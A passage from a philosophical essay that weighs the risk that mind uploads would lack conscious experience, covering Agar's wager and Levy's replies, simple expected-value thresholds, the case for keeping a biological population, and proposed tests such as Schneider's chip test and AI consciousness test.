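Searle's wager is modelled on Pascal's wager, in which the chance of an infinite reward makes it worth trying to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence seems. No reward in Searle's wager is infinite, so the size of the risk matters.

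Agar makes an exception for people who are about to die of cancer, for whom uploading could be rational because they have little to lose. He expects such people to be rare by the time uploading exists. He thinks medicine will first reach what the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which new therapies add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar thinks uploading will take longer because it requires a complete neuroscience and a way to turn all of it into computation.

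Agar also doubts that anyone could test the procedure beforehand. Surgeons might replace the part of a person's brain that does arithmetic with a chip and ask whether multiplying five by five felt any different. The person would probably notice only that the answer came to mind, as before. He compares gradual replacement to having Alzheimer's disease and an electronic assistant that supplies forgotten names, except that the patient might never learn that the assistant exists.

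### Levy's objections and Agar's concession

Agar had written that the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is right. The philosopher Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* (2011) that this forbids far too much. He argued that a rule against any action that might lead to death can't guide anyone, because too many actions fall under it. The rule would forbid crossing the road. A discussion on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies points out that it would also forbid fitting the brain with the electronic aids that Agar himself recommends, since there is some chance that replacing even one part of a brain ends consciousness.

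According to the blog post *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar accepted this criticism in his published reply, conceding that the risk of death must pass some threshold of reasonableness before it makes uploading irrational. He had already written in his 2011 article that a tiny chance of Searle being right might not be enough.

Levy also argued that uploading is less likely to kill than Agar supposes. Part of their disagreement was about what counts as death. Levy thought that someone could permanently lose consciousness without dying, on a modified version of the view that a person is a living organism. Agar found this puzzling, because uploading replaces the organism too. Agar seems to be right, and few people would choose to exist forever without experience even if philosophers agreed to call it survival.

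Agar supports his higher estimate with a principle of epistemic modesty. When other people have equally good access to the facts, reach a different conclusion and have no ulterior motive, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He adds that belief in conscious computers partly depends on other disputed doctrines, such as physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If conscious uploads required five independent claims to be true and each had a 90% chance, the chance of all five would be about 59%. But nearly any theory looks improbable if its critics list enough of its assumptions, and biological naturalism has assumptions too.

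Agar then asks readers to imagine an omniscient being who offers them a bet on their philosophical commitments. If they are right about physicalism, for example, they win a little money, and if they are wrong, they die. Agar is fairly sure of physicalism but wouldn't take the bet. *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* objects that the bet only restates Searle's wager in a more general form. The bet also makes the answer too easy, because hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of death for a small prize. Whether uploading resembles this bet depends on how large the benefits of uploading are.

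### How large a risk is worth taking

Agar gave no figure for his threshold, but a simple model supplies one. Let B be the value of staying biological and U the value of an upload's life if the upload is conscious. Count the life of an unconscious upload as zero, and let p be the probability that the upload is unconscious. Staying biological is worth B whichever theory is true. Uploading is worth U with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)U. Uploading is the better bet only if

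(1 − p)U > B

Dividing both sides by U and rearranging gives

p < 1 − B/U

| B | U | Upload only if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | about 5% |
| 100 | 125 | 20% |
| 100 | 150 | one third |
| 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 | 100 | 99% |

The last row describes someone with only days to live, for whom uploading is a good bet unless it is almost certain to fail. As the second row shows, Agar's 20% risk makes uploading a bad bet only if an uploaded life is worth less than 1.25 times as much as an enhanced biological one. Two people could therefore agree about consciousness and still disagree about uploading if one thinks U is 110 and the other thinks it is 1,000.

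People who care about their own survival need a higher p than people who ask only whether an upload is conscious. In Agar's table, the good outcome requires the upload to be both conscious and the same person. If there is a 20% chance that the upload is not conscious, and a 30% chance that a conscious upload would be someone else, the chance of a bad outcome is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%.

The formula also assumes a single chance to upload. A healthy person with centuries ahead could wait for better evidence before deciding, giving up only the extra value of some uploaded years. Waiting makes sense only if the evidence is likely to improve, and Agar is pessimistic about that. He notes that philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about conscious experience seriously, while physicists treat ancient physics as a historical curiosity.

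### What an uploaded life is worth

Agar's case depends on U being close to B. By the time uploading is possible, he expects people who keep their brains to live far longer, free of disease, and to learn languages easily and play better bridge. Uploading would offer vastly more intelligence, but people have few desires that only vastly more intelligence could satisfy. He compares the choice to one between two lottery tickets, a one in ten chance of $1 million and a one in a thousand chance of $100 million. Both have an expected payout of $100,000, but most people would prefer the first, because $100 million would not improve their lives a hundred times as much as $1 million.

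This is a good reason not to measure U by processing speed or intelligence. But if U measures how much a person would value the uploaded life, it already includes this effect, and lowering U for caution would count the effect twice. Only someone who dislikes risk for its own sake has a reason to set a stricter threshold than the formula gives.

Levy replied, according to IEET, that the value of a prize depends on where a person starts. Most people would take a certain £1 million over a 1% chance of £150 million, but someone who already had many millions might not. People who had already enjoyed healthy biological lives for centuries might likewise find more of the same unexciting. Agar had considered a similar case, in which Donald Trump prefers the long shot at $100 million because $1 million means little to him. Agar answered that nobody can see things from the standpoint of a superintelligence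 before becoming one. But Levy's objection depends only on the standpoint of the people who will actually face the choice, and Agar can't assume that their desires will match ours. That doesn't show that they would value uploading highly.

Agar also suspects that radical enhancement could be worse than modest enhancement. Parents would be as horrified to learn that they will stop caring about their children as to learn that they won't be able to protect them. In his reply to Levy, he adds that vastly expanded minds might merge and lose their individuality. These worries apply to Kurzweil's version of uploading, in which minds keep growing until they fill the universe, but not to an upload who only wants to go on living at normal speed in a pleasant virtual town. However, that upload also gains less compared with a healthy biological person.

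Speed is the most obvious reason to think U could be very large, since an em at Hanson's typical speed would live a thousand years in one calendar year. Agar wonders whether the speed itself might end experience, since the brain's fastest processes, such as adjusting posture to keep balance, are mostly unconscious. But those processes are fast relative to the rest of the same brain, and speeding up the whole brain equally would not change their relative speed. If Agar were right anyway, greater speed would raise p as well as U.

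Other people's choices can change B. If friends, employers and institutions uploaded to keep pace with machines, a motive Chalmers describes, biological life could become lonelier and less secure. If B fell from 100 to 50 while U stayed at 150, the threshold would rise from one third to two thirds. Someone who puts p at 40% would then go from refusing to upload to accepting, without having learned anything new about consciousness.

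### One gamble for everyone

If each of eight billion people had an operation with an independent 20% risk of death, about 1.6 billion would die and 6.4 billion would survive, with very little variation. Suppose instead that everyone uploads and there is a 20% chance that ordinary computers can't support experience. The expected number of survivors is still 6.4 billion, but there is an 80% chance that everyone keeps their experience and a 20% chance that nobody does. The losses don't average out because all the uploads depend on the same theory. Running people on different kinds of hardware would make the losses average out somewhat more, since a machine built like a brain might have experience where an ordinary processor had none.

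According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how extinction risk affects willingness to invest in the future, people who aren't purely selfish can hedge against their own deaths by having children, but they can't hedge against human extinction this way. After a disastrous operation, the survivors could look after the orphans and finish the work of the dead. If everyone had uploaded and the uploads were unconscious, no conscious person would be left to do either.

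Surgeons would also notice if an operation killed a fifth of its patients, and they would stop performing it. Mass uploading would produce no such warning, because unconscious uploads would appear to be doing well and nobody would be left with any experience to compare with their reports.

The loss might be reversible in principle. Peter Gerdes, a commenter on Econlib, doubts that humans could go extinct once brain emulations exist, since making synthetic egg and sperm cells and assembling a human genome would be easier than scanning brains. An unconscious civilisation could do this out of historical curiosity, for example, but it would have no reason to do it to restore experience, because it would believe that it was already conscious. New humans also wouldn't bring back the people who had uploaded.

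A single person's upload makes almost no difference to whether humanity survives biologically, so people would reasonably consider mainly their own B, U and p rather than the risk to humanity. If enough of them put p below their own thresholds and uploaded, humanity would take that risk without anyone having decided that it should.

### Keeping some people biological

It seems natural to hedge by having a few people stay biological. On the simplest calculation, this gains nothing. If a share f of the population stays biological and the rest upload, the expected value per person is

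fB + (1 − f)(1 − p)U

Expected value is linear in f, so it is always highest when either everyone or nobody uploads. With B = 100, U = 150 and p = 20%, it is 120 if everyone uploads, 100 if nobody does, and 118 if a tenth of the population stays biological. Each person who stays biological adds 100 whatever happens to the uploads, but would have added 120 on average by uploading.

The answer changes if people can learn from the outcome. Suppose the same payoffs recur for ten generations. If everyone uploads at the start, the expected total is 1,200 per person in the population. If a tenth stay biological throughout and nobody ever learns whether uploads are conscious, it is 1,180. But suppose researchers find out for certain by the second generation. If uploads are conscious, the holdouts upload, and if they aren't, biological humans repopulate the world. Assuming for simplicity that this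 happens at once, the later generations are worth an average of 140 each (0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 100), and the total rises to 1,378.

With these numbers, the reserve is worthwhile if the chance of the discovery is above about 10%. If only 1% of people stayed biological, or 80 million in a world of eight billion, less would be given up and the required chance would fall to about 1%. The calculation ignores the longer time a smaller population would take to recover.

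This argument depends on our being able to learn whether uploads are conscious, and experiments on human brains may never settle that question. Even so, someone who thinks there is a one in twenty chance of an answer in the next few centuries has a reason to want a small reserve of people who don't upload. If everyone uploaded, it is hard to see how anyone would discover that uploads weren't conscious.

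The second reason to hedge doesn't depend on learning. Many people would consider the end of all human experience worse than the sum of the individual losses, because it would also prevent any later conscious generations. Let L be this extra loss per person. Uploading everyone is then worth 120 − 0.2L, while keeping a tenth biological is still worth 118, because human experience wouldn't end. The reserve is better if L exceeds 10, so total extinction has to be only slightly worse than the separate losses to justify hedging. Someone who cares only about people alive now, and treats each loss separately, can still reject hedging.

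### What refusal would cost

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth thinks people are far more likely to die from caution than from uploading. In *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010), a man learns that an aneurysm deep in his brain is about to burst. His doctor offers an operation that cools the brain to 10°C and stops all signalling between neurons for an hour. The man has read that the conscious self emerges from continuous brain activity, so he concludes that whoever wakes up won't be him and refuses. The aneurysm kills him a week later. Years afterwards, his son learns that the operation works and says his father died of bad philosophy.

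Surgeons have used the operation in a limited way since the late 1950s. Hayworth expects our grandchildren to speak of us as the son does of his father. He predicts that uploading will be as ordinary as laser eye surgery by 2110, and argues that people who have their brains preserved in plastic now could be uploaded then.

Hayworth is mostly concerned with the self. He distinguishes a person's moment-to-moment point of view from their store of memories, skills and habits. He argues that the point of view is tiny and much the same in everyone, so the store is what makes each of us unique, and that it can be copied from the brain's wiring. Most neuroscientists would accept part of this. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports broad agreement among 312 of them that memories have a physical basis that doesn't depend on continuous activity.

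The operation shows that experience can return after brain activity stops, but not that it can move to a computer, because the patient wakes up with the same living brain. Biological naturalists and proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) would both expect him to feel as he did before. Hayworth also describes stroke patients who lose the left half of their visual world without noticing, to show how little the momentary self contains. But this evidence helps the sceptics too, because if people can fail to notice so large a loss, an upload's confidence that nothing is missing is less reassuring.

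His story does show that refusing can be the fatal mistake. About 60 million people die every year. If uploading were available to all of them and had an 80% chance of preserving their experience, each year of delay would lose an expected 48 million lives. So although refusing is the cautious choice for a healthy person with centuries to live, it is the wrong choice for someone in a hospice.

People who upload only when they are dying barely reduce the biological population, because they have already had their children and lived most of their lives. The strongest argument for uploading therefore doesn't conflict with the strongest argument for keeping some humans biological. The two conflict when healthy people, especially the young, upload in large numbers for a faster or richer life rather than rescue from death.

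### The value of an all-upload future

If uploads feel, refusing could also prevent a very large number of worthwhile lives from ever existing. When Caplan asked Hanson to rate several futures, Hanson used a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop any kind of AI and eventually go extinct naturally, 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 to that same future if biological humans go extinct a year later.

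Caplan was appalled that human extinction could lower the score by only a tenth of a point. He wrote on Econlib that he did not expect machines to kill everyone, but that it would be "the worst thing that ever happened" and no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he thinks it is.

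Hanson's scores assume that ems are conscious. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are not, and that a future containing only unconscious ems is worth zero. Suppose also that biological humans living beside unconscious ems would be as well off as in Hanson's future without AI, which scored 2. The em future is then worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2, or 4.4, if biological humans survive, and 0.8 × 4.9, or 3.92, if they don't. Their extinction lowers the score by 0.48 points, compared with 0.1 if ems are certain to be conscious. The all-em future still scores higher than a future without AI unless the chance that ems are unconscious exceeds about 59%. On Hanson's own values, doubt about whether ems are conscious therefore gives little reason to avoid the em era but a strong reason to make sure that biological humans outlast it.

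Doubt about whether ems are conscious isn't enough to support Caplan's position that even an infinite number of them wouldn't compensate at all for the loss of humanity. If there is any chance that ems feel, and each conscious em adds some value, an infinite number of them has infinite expected value. Caplan must therefore be certain that ems lack experience, or hold that the value of extra lives has a limit, or think the loss of humanity is a kind of harm that other lives can't offset. The last two are respectable views about value, and neither depends on what ems are made of.

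The physicist Max Tegmark has called a universe without consciousness a "waste of space". Hanson could share that view and still disagree with him about whether an em civilisation would be such a universe. Tegmark's remark is about how bad it would be if uploads felt nothing, not how likely that is.

Conscious uploads might also live badly, which would make U lower than B or even negative. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, an emulated woman whom developers copy many times and put through many human lifetimes of mental processing to make her safe. The paper grants that science may never rule out views on which she lacks consciousness because she isn't biological. But there is so much of this processing that the expected harm is enormous even if there is only a 1% chance that emulations have moral interests. So someone who puts p at 99% and would never upload still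 has a strong reason to care how other people treat uploads. Someone who expects their copies to become overworked employees should refuse to upload however low p is.

### If value does not require experience

All these calculations count an unconscious upload's life as worth nothing. If its life has some value V, perhaps because it finishes the person's book or looks after their children, uploading is the better bet when

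p < (U − B)/(U − V)

With B = 100 and U = 150, a V of 50 raises the threshold from one third to one half. If V equals B and U is higher than both, uploading is the better bet whatever p is.

However, the value of uploading may not go to the person who uploads. A mother might be glad that something will raise her children as she would have, and reasonably think of it like life insurance, as a way to provide for them after her death. If the technology allowed it, she could do the same without dying by making a nondestructive copy. Agar opposes such copies too, because he sees little chance of a stable political settlement between humans whose abilities barely change and uploads whose power grows exponentially.

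Views about what makes a life go well give some idea of how many people would assign V a positive value. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023), only 12.7% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that well-being consists entirely of experience, which implies that V is zero. Another 53.2% preferred a list of objective goods, such as knowledge or friendship, and 18.6% thought well-being was the satisfaction of desires. Most therefore don't regard experience as the only thing that matters to well-being, but many of them may still think that an unconscious being can't have real friendships or desires, so the survey doesn't show that they would value its life.

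For humanity as a whole, V is the value of a civilisation that feels nothing. If V were close to B, the unnoticed end of experience would be a much smaller disaster, and there would be little reason to keep anyone biological.

### Survey evidence on the probability

The PhilPapers survey also asked whether a person would survive if a digital emulation replaced their brain. Of about a thousand philosophers who answered, 54.2% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27.5% towards "survival", while 18.4% gave another answer. Among those who chose a side, two thirds chose death. If someone adopted that figure as their p, uploading would be worthwhile only if an uploaded life were about three times as valuable as a biological one.

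Some philosophers who answered "death" may think the upload would be conscious but a different person, so this result doesn't mean there is a 66% chance that uploads feel nothing. The same survey asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter, and 40.1% called that death, although the copy would have a living brain. Doubts about identity probably explain much of the uploading result too.

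The survey's question about other minds is more relevant to the risk for humanity. It asked which groups contain some conscious members, and 39.2% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards including future AI systems, while 26.8% rejected or leaned against including them. About a third took neither side. Counting only those who took a side would suggest a p of around 40%, but the question was not about emulations, and it allowed for AI built on any kind of hardware. The share of philosophers who favour an answer is also not the probability that it is true, since 54% of a group could favour it only slightly.

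Agar appealed to modesty because he suspected that a poll of philosophers of mind would show some hostility to Searle's argument. But in a survey of philosophers in general, 67.1% said that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese and 17.8% said that it does. Most of them don't specialise in the mind, and someone can deny that the room understands anything and still expect a neuron-by-neuron emulation to feel pain. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss Searle's side of the wager as a fringe view.

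People already interested in preservation are more optimistic about surviving as uploads. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents claimed to care as much about the person they would be 200 years after destructive uploading as about themselves today. The write-up calls this baffling and questions whether they would really accept a 1% risk of death now as willingly as a 1% risk to the simulated person in 200 years.

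None of these figures is precise enough to settle a close decision. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) raises a similar objection to proposals to protect AI systems whose probability of sentience passes a set level, since those probabilities are themselves deeply uncertain. For uploading, the uncertainty matters only when the threshold falls within the plausible range of p. Suppose someone thinks p lies somewhere between 20% and 66%, and their B is 100. If U is 110, the threshold is 9% and they should stay biological. If U is 1,000, the threshold is 90% and they should upload. If U is 150, the threshold is one third, and the decision depends on where p falls within that range, which nobody knows how to estimate more precisely.

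## Precautions proposed by advocates and critics of uploading

People who can't estimate the chance that uploads feel nothing can still try to make a mistake less likely or easier to undo. Advocates of uploading have mostly proposed safer ways of doing it. Critics want people to refuse or wait. Some philosophers have looked for a test that would show whether silicon can support experience before anyone's life depends on the answer.

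### Uploading gradually

Chalmers calls gradual uploading "certainly the safest method", mainly with the risk in mind that the upload might be someone else. In his example, surgeons replace 1% of the brain of a man called Dave with silicon each month for 100 months. Dave surely survives the first month, and if he survives every later month too, the silicon system at the end is still Dave. If an opponent claims that one of the replacements kills him, the surgeons could divide it into smaller ones, down to single neurons, which people lose all the time without dying. Chalmers adds that if Dave stays awake throughout and only a few neurons are replaced at a time, a single stream of consciousness would run from the living brain to the silicon one. He considers this an extremely strong reason to think that Dave is still there.

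A sudden upload is less reassuring. If technicians scanned Dave without harming him, there would be a biological Dave and a digital one, and it would be natural to say the biological one was Dave. It is hard to see why killing him would make the digital one Dave instead. Chalmers has replies to this argument but isn't sure they work. He would be happy to upload gradually if the alternative was living in a biological body that became slower and slower compared with everyone else.

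Chalmers's argument about Dave assumes that parts with the same function preserve consciousness, so it doesn't address whether silicon can support experience. Dave's stream of consciousness can run unbroken only if that assumption is true. Chalmers supports it with a separate argument about fading experience, which a sceptic can resist. If strict biological naturalists are right, Dave's experience ends at some point during the hundred months. Unlike someone whose brain was destroyed by a scanner, he could halt the procedure after thirty months, but he would never notice anything that gave him a reason to halt it.

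Replacing the brain gradually addresses doubts about the substrate only if the new parts are physically capable of supporting consciousness. Under integrated information theory (IIT), for example, chips in the brain might be suitable where a remote computer would not. A careful patient would therefore want to know the type of replacement parts as well as the pace of replacement.

### Keeping the original brain

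If an upload made by a nondestructive scan turned out to feel nothing, the original person would still be alive and conscious. Scanning a whole population this way would also leave as many biological people as before. But the originals still age and die, so the protection lasts only one lifetime unless biological people keep having children. It also does little for someone who wants to upload to escape death, because their biological life still ends.

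Chalmers describes a future in which technicians make a series of uploads from one preserved brain as scanning improves, then reactivate the brain itself, which he compares to waking from a long coma. If scientists had learned in the meantime that the uploads were unconscious, reactivating the brain would still bring back a conscious person.

The physical obstacle to this plan is that today's scans destroy the brain, so a person could not be scanned and also keep the brain for revival. The American company Nectome is developing a chemical method meant to keep a brain's wiring intact, but keeping the wiring readable doesn't necessarily leave tissue that could be revived. A patient may have to choose between the best preparation for uploading and the best one for revival.

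The other obstacle is that uploads may have little motive to revive anyone biologically. Chalmers points out that people who have their brains preserved can leave instructions, and that their views about uploading should affect what they write. Someone who doubts that uploads feel anything could ask to be revived as living tissue or not at all. But if everyone else had been uploaded, uploads would have to carry out the request. They would think uploading had worked, and might see no point in the trouble and expense of reviving a body. If an upload of the same person already existed, the revived original would also have a claim to the upload's home and savings.

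### Treating every emulation as if it could feel

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, has proposed that people who build emulations should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original, and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a laboratory that would give a mouse an anaesthetic before surgery should do the equivalent for an emulated mouse. This would prevent cruelty if the emulation can feel, at the risk of wasting a little effort if it can't.

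The rule is sensible, but it guards against treating conscious uploads as if they felt nothing. Human experience would end through the opposite mistake, believing that uploads are conscious when they are not. People should allow for the possibility that an upload suffers when deciding how to treat it, and for the possibility that it feels nothing when deciding whether to become one. These attitudes are consistent, since in each case the person is avoiding the worse error, but they could be hard to combine in public life. A government that gave uploads the full rights of persons might find it awkward to warn citizens that uploading could end their experience, and uploads would probably find the warning insulting.

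A ban on conscious machines could make an unnoticed end of conscious experience more likely. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", meaning artificial systems that have experience, because he fears that they would suffer. Regulators who adopted such a moratorium and accepted IIT would forbid uploads on neuromorphic hardware and permit them on ordinary computers, where, according to IIT, they would feel almost nothing.

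### Refusing to upload

Agar advises people to enhance their biological brains and stop well short of uploading. In his view, they could accept electronic replacements for peripheral parts of the mind, but not for the parts that produce thoughts they consider essential to their conscious experience, even if the replacements would work better. This advice follows from his wager that a modest chance of ending one's conscious experience outweighs the benefits of a faster mind.

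Deciding what counts as peripheral is difficult. Agar's example is the processing of visual information. An artificial retina should not be a concern, since it only supplies the brain with signals. A chip that replaced the visual cortex is more worrying because, if IIT is right, Agar's cautious patient could lose the experience of seeing without noticing.

Evidence from brain injuries could help identify which implants are safer. People can lose the cerebellum and remain conscious, so an implant there is much less risky than one in the cortex. This rule does not require a theory of consciousness, but it is imperfect, because a part that people can live without may contribute something to their experience while they have it.

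Refusing to upload protects only those who refuse. Agar admits that people may upload even though he considers it irrational, and he expects there to be many uploads who could be asked how they feel. He therefore suggests that artificial intelligence researchers take the risk into account now and avoid the more dangerous paths. He doesn't say which paths those are, and research on neural prostheses advances both the enhancements he prefers and the uploading he opposes.

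### Waiting for the science

In *How Philosophy of Mind can Shape the Future*, Susan Schneider and Pete Mandik consider an outcome in which all humans upload and only other animals are still conscious. They call this an unfathomable loss that no gain in intelligence would offset, and think even the slightest chance of it is a reason for caution in developing uploading and brain implants. They describe a precautionary stance under which people should not enhance themselves by moving from carbon to silicon unless someone has confirmed that consciousness survives the change.

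If everyone had to follow this rule, they could be waiting forever. Schneider and Mandik think that science alone can't settle whether people can survive radical changes to the brain, because the answer also depends on philosophical views about the self and the mind. They don't recommend a ban, and they want a pluralistic society to make room for people at both extremes, including those with what Mandik calls "metaphysical daring", who bet that their minds will survive the move to silicon. That tolerance is fair to individuals, but it doesn't reduce the risk to humanity, since a mass conversion would happen anyway if enough individuals took the bet.

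Waiting would not stop other people's research. Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* (2025), writes that AI development will not wait for philosophers and cognitive scientists to agree on what makes a machine conscious. Schwitzgebel expects society to build thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious. He notes that in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Both philosophers are writing about AI, but their point also applies to uploads, because the engineering can advance before anyone knows whether uploads are conscious.

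Some advocates hope that emulation research will supply the missing science. In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons suggests that brain models could help researchers link neural firing to personality and consciousness and test hypotheses quickly. An emulation would make some experiments easier. Researchers could silence one region in the model, see whether the emulated person still reported seeing a red cup, and then check the prediction in living patients. They would learn which processes produce the report, but not whether the model felt anything when making it.

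A narrower rule would ask healthy people to wait but let dying people upload, since they have the most to gain and their uploading would barely reduce the biological population. However, the number of uploads who persuasively claim to be conscious would keep growing, and so would the pressure to lift the restriction, without any new evidence about whether uploads have experiences.

### The chip test

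Schneider proposed a way to get that evidence in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe her chip test in roughly these steps:

1. Doctors temporarily suppress one small region of a volunteer's brain and let a silicon chip do its work.
2. The volunteer pays attention to their own experience and looks for anything missing.
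3. If something has gone, they report it and the procedure stops.
4. If nothing has gone, the doctors move on to another region, until chips have replaced the whole brain.

If the volunteer notices no loss by the end of the replacements, Schneider would take this as good reason to think that the chips support experience. She trusts people's reports after a single small replacement, when nearly all of their brain is still biological, but she would not trust a person with a fully silicon brain just because they said they were conscious. The chips must be smaller than any region that a theory treats as the whole basis of consciousness, so that any loss would be gradual.

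A failed test would prove little by itself, because the engineers might have built a bad chip. Schneider and Mandik call such a case a "substitution failure". Many years of failures would begin to suggest that silicon itself was the cause, although scientists could still be missing something.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that someone who distrusts the final report has no good reason to trust the earlier ones. As Schwitzgebel argued about Joe, introspection can miss a loss when it receives the same signals as before. A chip that replaced the region responsible for feeling thirsty would send those signals even if it wasn't designed to deceive, because engineers built it to do what the region did.

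Whether the fully silicon person introspects wrongly or not at all doesn't matter, since either failure could have begun partway through the replacement. Going slowly gives no protection, since people often miss gradual changes more easily than sudden ones. Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that the test has an "audience problem" because people who already expect silicon to support experience don't need it, and most people who doubt this shouldn't find it convincing.

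Schneider and Mandik doubt that a silicon part could ever do everything a neuron does. They suggest that if a chip failed to produce experience, it would probably also fail to send the right signals to the rest of the brain, and the volunteer would behave oddly, as people do after some brain injuries. They mention patients who deny their blindness. But other people notice that blindness only because the patients can't see, and a chip that handled vision properly wouldn't cause any such visible problem, even if it ended visual experience.

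The chip test can therefore detect a loss of experience only if the loss also changes what the brain does. If engineers could never build a working replacement for some region, people would still have a strong practical reason not to upload, whatever the explanation. If the chips worked perfectly, the result would count against the idea that experience does something silicon can't imitate, but not against IIT or biological naturalism.

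Udell and Schwitzgebel see another use for the chip test. An upload made in a single step might behave like the original person but work very differently inside, for instance by processing signals in one direction with few loops. Chips that had to exchange signals with living brain regions at every stage would be more likely to keep something like the brain's organisation. Supporters of IIT might use the test to check for this, although they would still need to examine the wiring inside each chip.

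### Questioning an isolated machine

Schneider devised her other test with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, and they explain it in *Is Anyone Home?* (Scientific American, 2017). Nearly every adult quickly understands stories in which two people swap bodies, a ghost leaves its body, or a soul survives death. Schneider and Turner think people find these ideas easy because they know from the inside what it is like to be conscious. A being without experience should struggle with them, much as someone deaf from birth would struggle to appreciate a Bach concerto.

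Schneider and Turner's AI consciousness test is a conversation with increasingly difficult questions. The examiner first asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, then how it handles ideas such as body swaps and the afterlife, and then whether it can discuss philosophical ideas about consciousness. At the most demanding level, the examiner checks whether the machine invents such ideas by itself. To prevent it from learning the answers from people, its developers keep it away from the internet and from information about consciousness and neuroscience until the test is over. Schneider and Turner treat a pass as sufficient evidence of experience, but a failure shows little, since a baby would fail too.

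Udell and Schwitzgebel point out how hard it would be to teach the machine the right amount. One sample question asks if it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. To answer, it has to know about survival and death, and probably about sadness. A clever machine might link deletion to death and death to sadness, and reply that the news would make it sad, without feeling anything. Anyone who already worried that the machine could talk convincingly without having experiences should have the same worry about this answer. Bishop (2018), a sceptic about conscious computers, calls the test "purely behavioral" in a reply also titled *Is Anyone Home?*

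The test is even less suitable for uploads. An upload of an adult would retain what that person had heard about ghosts, souls and consciousness, so no one could isolate it from human ideas. Researchers might instead emulate a newborn's brain and raise it without such information, but this would be cruel if the emulation could feel, and the test would still fail. If a biological child raised the same way would eventually wonder about life after death, an accurate emulation of that child would too, whether or not it had any experience.

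### Why a neutral test is hard to find

Tests of what a system says or does cannot show whether an upload is conscious, because an accurate emulation would say and do what the original would either way. Researchers could measure something physical instead, but they would need a theory of consciousness to decide what to measure.

The perturbational complexity index, which doctors have used to detect consciousness in patients who can't respond, illustrates the difficulty of testing an upload for consciousness. A researcher could apply a simulated magnetic pulse to the upload's simulated cortex and measure the complexity of the response. An accurate emulation would respond as the living cortex would have, so the upload of an alert person would get an alert person's score. The researcher could instead disturb the computer's physical circuits and measure their response, but only someone who already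 believed that experience depends on those circuits would accept the result as showing whether the upload was conscious.

Schneider and Mandik suggest looking for evidence elsewhere in the universe. If astronomers found silicon-based life that had evolved without any contact with biological species, and these creatures talked about what their experiences were like, nobody could dismiss the talk as imitation. The discovery would make it more plausible that silicon can support experience. But the evidence would be about living silicon, so a biological naturalist who thinks experience depends on metabolism could accept that the creatures were conscious and still doubt that a computer was.

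Udell and Schwitzgebel still think both of Schneider's tests are worth having if people use them alongside particular theories or other evidence. For someone considering an upload, the tests would be most useful as quality control. If a volunteer reported a loss, or an emulation talked strangely about its own mind, that would show that the engineers had copied something badly.

### Choosing the hardware

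People could also upload only to machines that would be capable of experience according to more theories of consciousness. Functionalists would accept neuromorphic hardware whose parts act on one another as neurons do, and proponents of integrated information theory would have much less reason to object to it than to an ordinary computer.

Running an upload on suitable neuromorphic hardware instead of an ordinary computer can greatly reduce the risk that it lacks experience like the original's. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives functionalism a 50% chance of being true, IIT 20% and strict biological naturalism 30%. On these estimates, if the copying is accurate, an upload on an ordinary computer has a 50% chance of having such experience. The neuromorphic hardware raises that chance to 70%, which cuts the risk from 50% to 30% without any new knowledge about consciousness.

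Inspectors could also check a machine's physical design without asking the upload how it feels. They couldn't rely on the machine's label, because a chip that shared one circuit among a thousand model neurons, or sent all their signals through one channel, would bring back the bottlenecks of an ordinary computer. Since inspectors couldn't calculate the machine's integrated information, they would have to judge it by its resemblance to real neurons, and no one knows how close that resemblance must be.

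Competition would work against such a rule. If suitable hardware cost 20% more than ordinary processors, uploads who insisted on it couldn't live on the subsistence wages Hanson expects, and employers would hire copies running on the cheaper machines. An upload's owner could also move its file to an ordinary data centre overnight. The upload would wake up and report no difference, so the rule would work only if someone checked the machines regularly.

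Neuromorphic hardware wouldn't satisfy strict biological naturalists, because a chip that behaves like a network of neurons is still not alive. Albantakis and Tononi argue in *What we are is more than what we do* that if a causal structure accounts for every aspect of an experience, nothing is left for biology to explain. A biological naturalist can reply that this assumes integrated information theory has explained experience, which is what the two sides dispute. On a more moderate version of biological naturalism, the hardware might help, but engineers don't know which property to build in.

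Hardware made from living cells might satisfy more critics. Schwitzgebel points out that future artificial systems could contain neural tissue, and that no well-known argument tries to rule out experience in every possible artificial system. Like Searle, the physicist Roger Penrose limited his doubts to standard twentieth-century designs. In principle, engineers could grow living neurons and connect them according to a person's connectome. No one knows how to do this, and the result would lose most of what attracts people to uploading, since living tissue ages, can't run a thousand times faster and can't easily be backed up.

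### Maintaining a biological population

A reserve of biological people would keep human experience going whichever theory is true, and could slowly repopulate the world if uploads turned out to be unconscious. At 2% growth a year, about the peak rate of world population growth in the 1960s, 80 million people would take roughly 230 years to become eight billion, and one million would take about 450 years. Uploads running at Hanson's typical speed would live through 230,000 subjective years during the shorter period, so any agreement protecting the biological population would have to last a very long time from their point of view.

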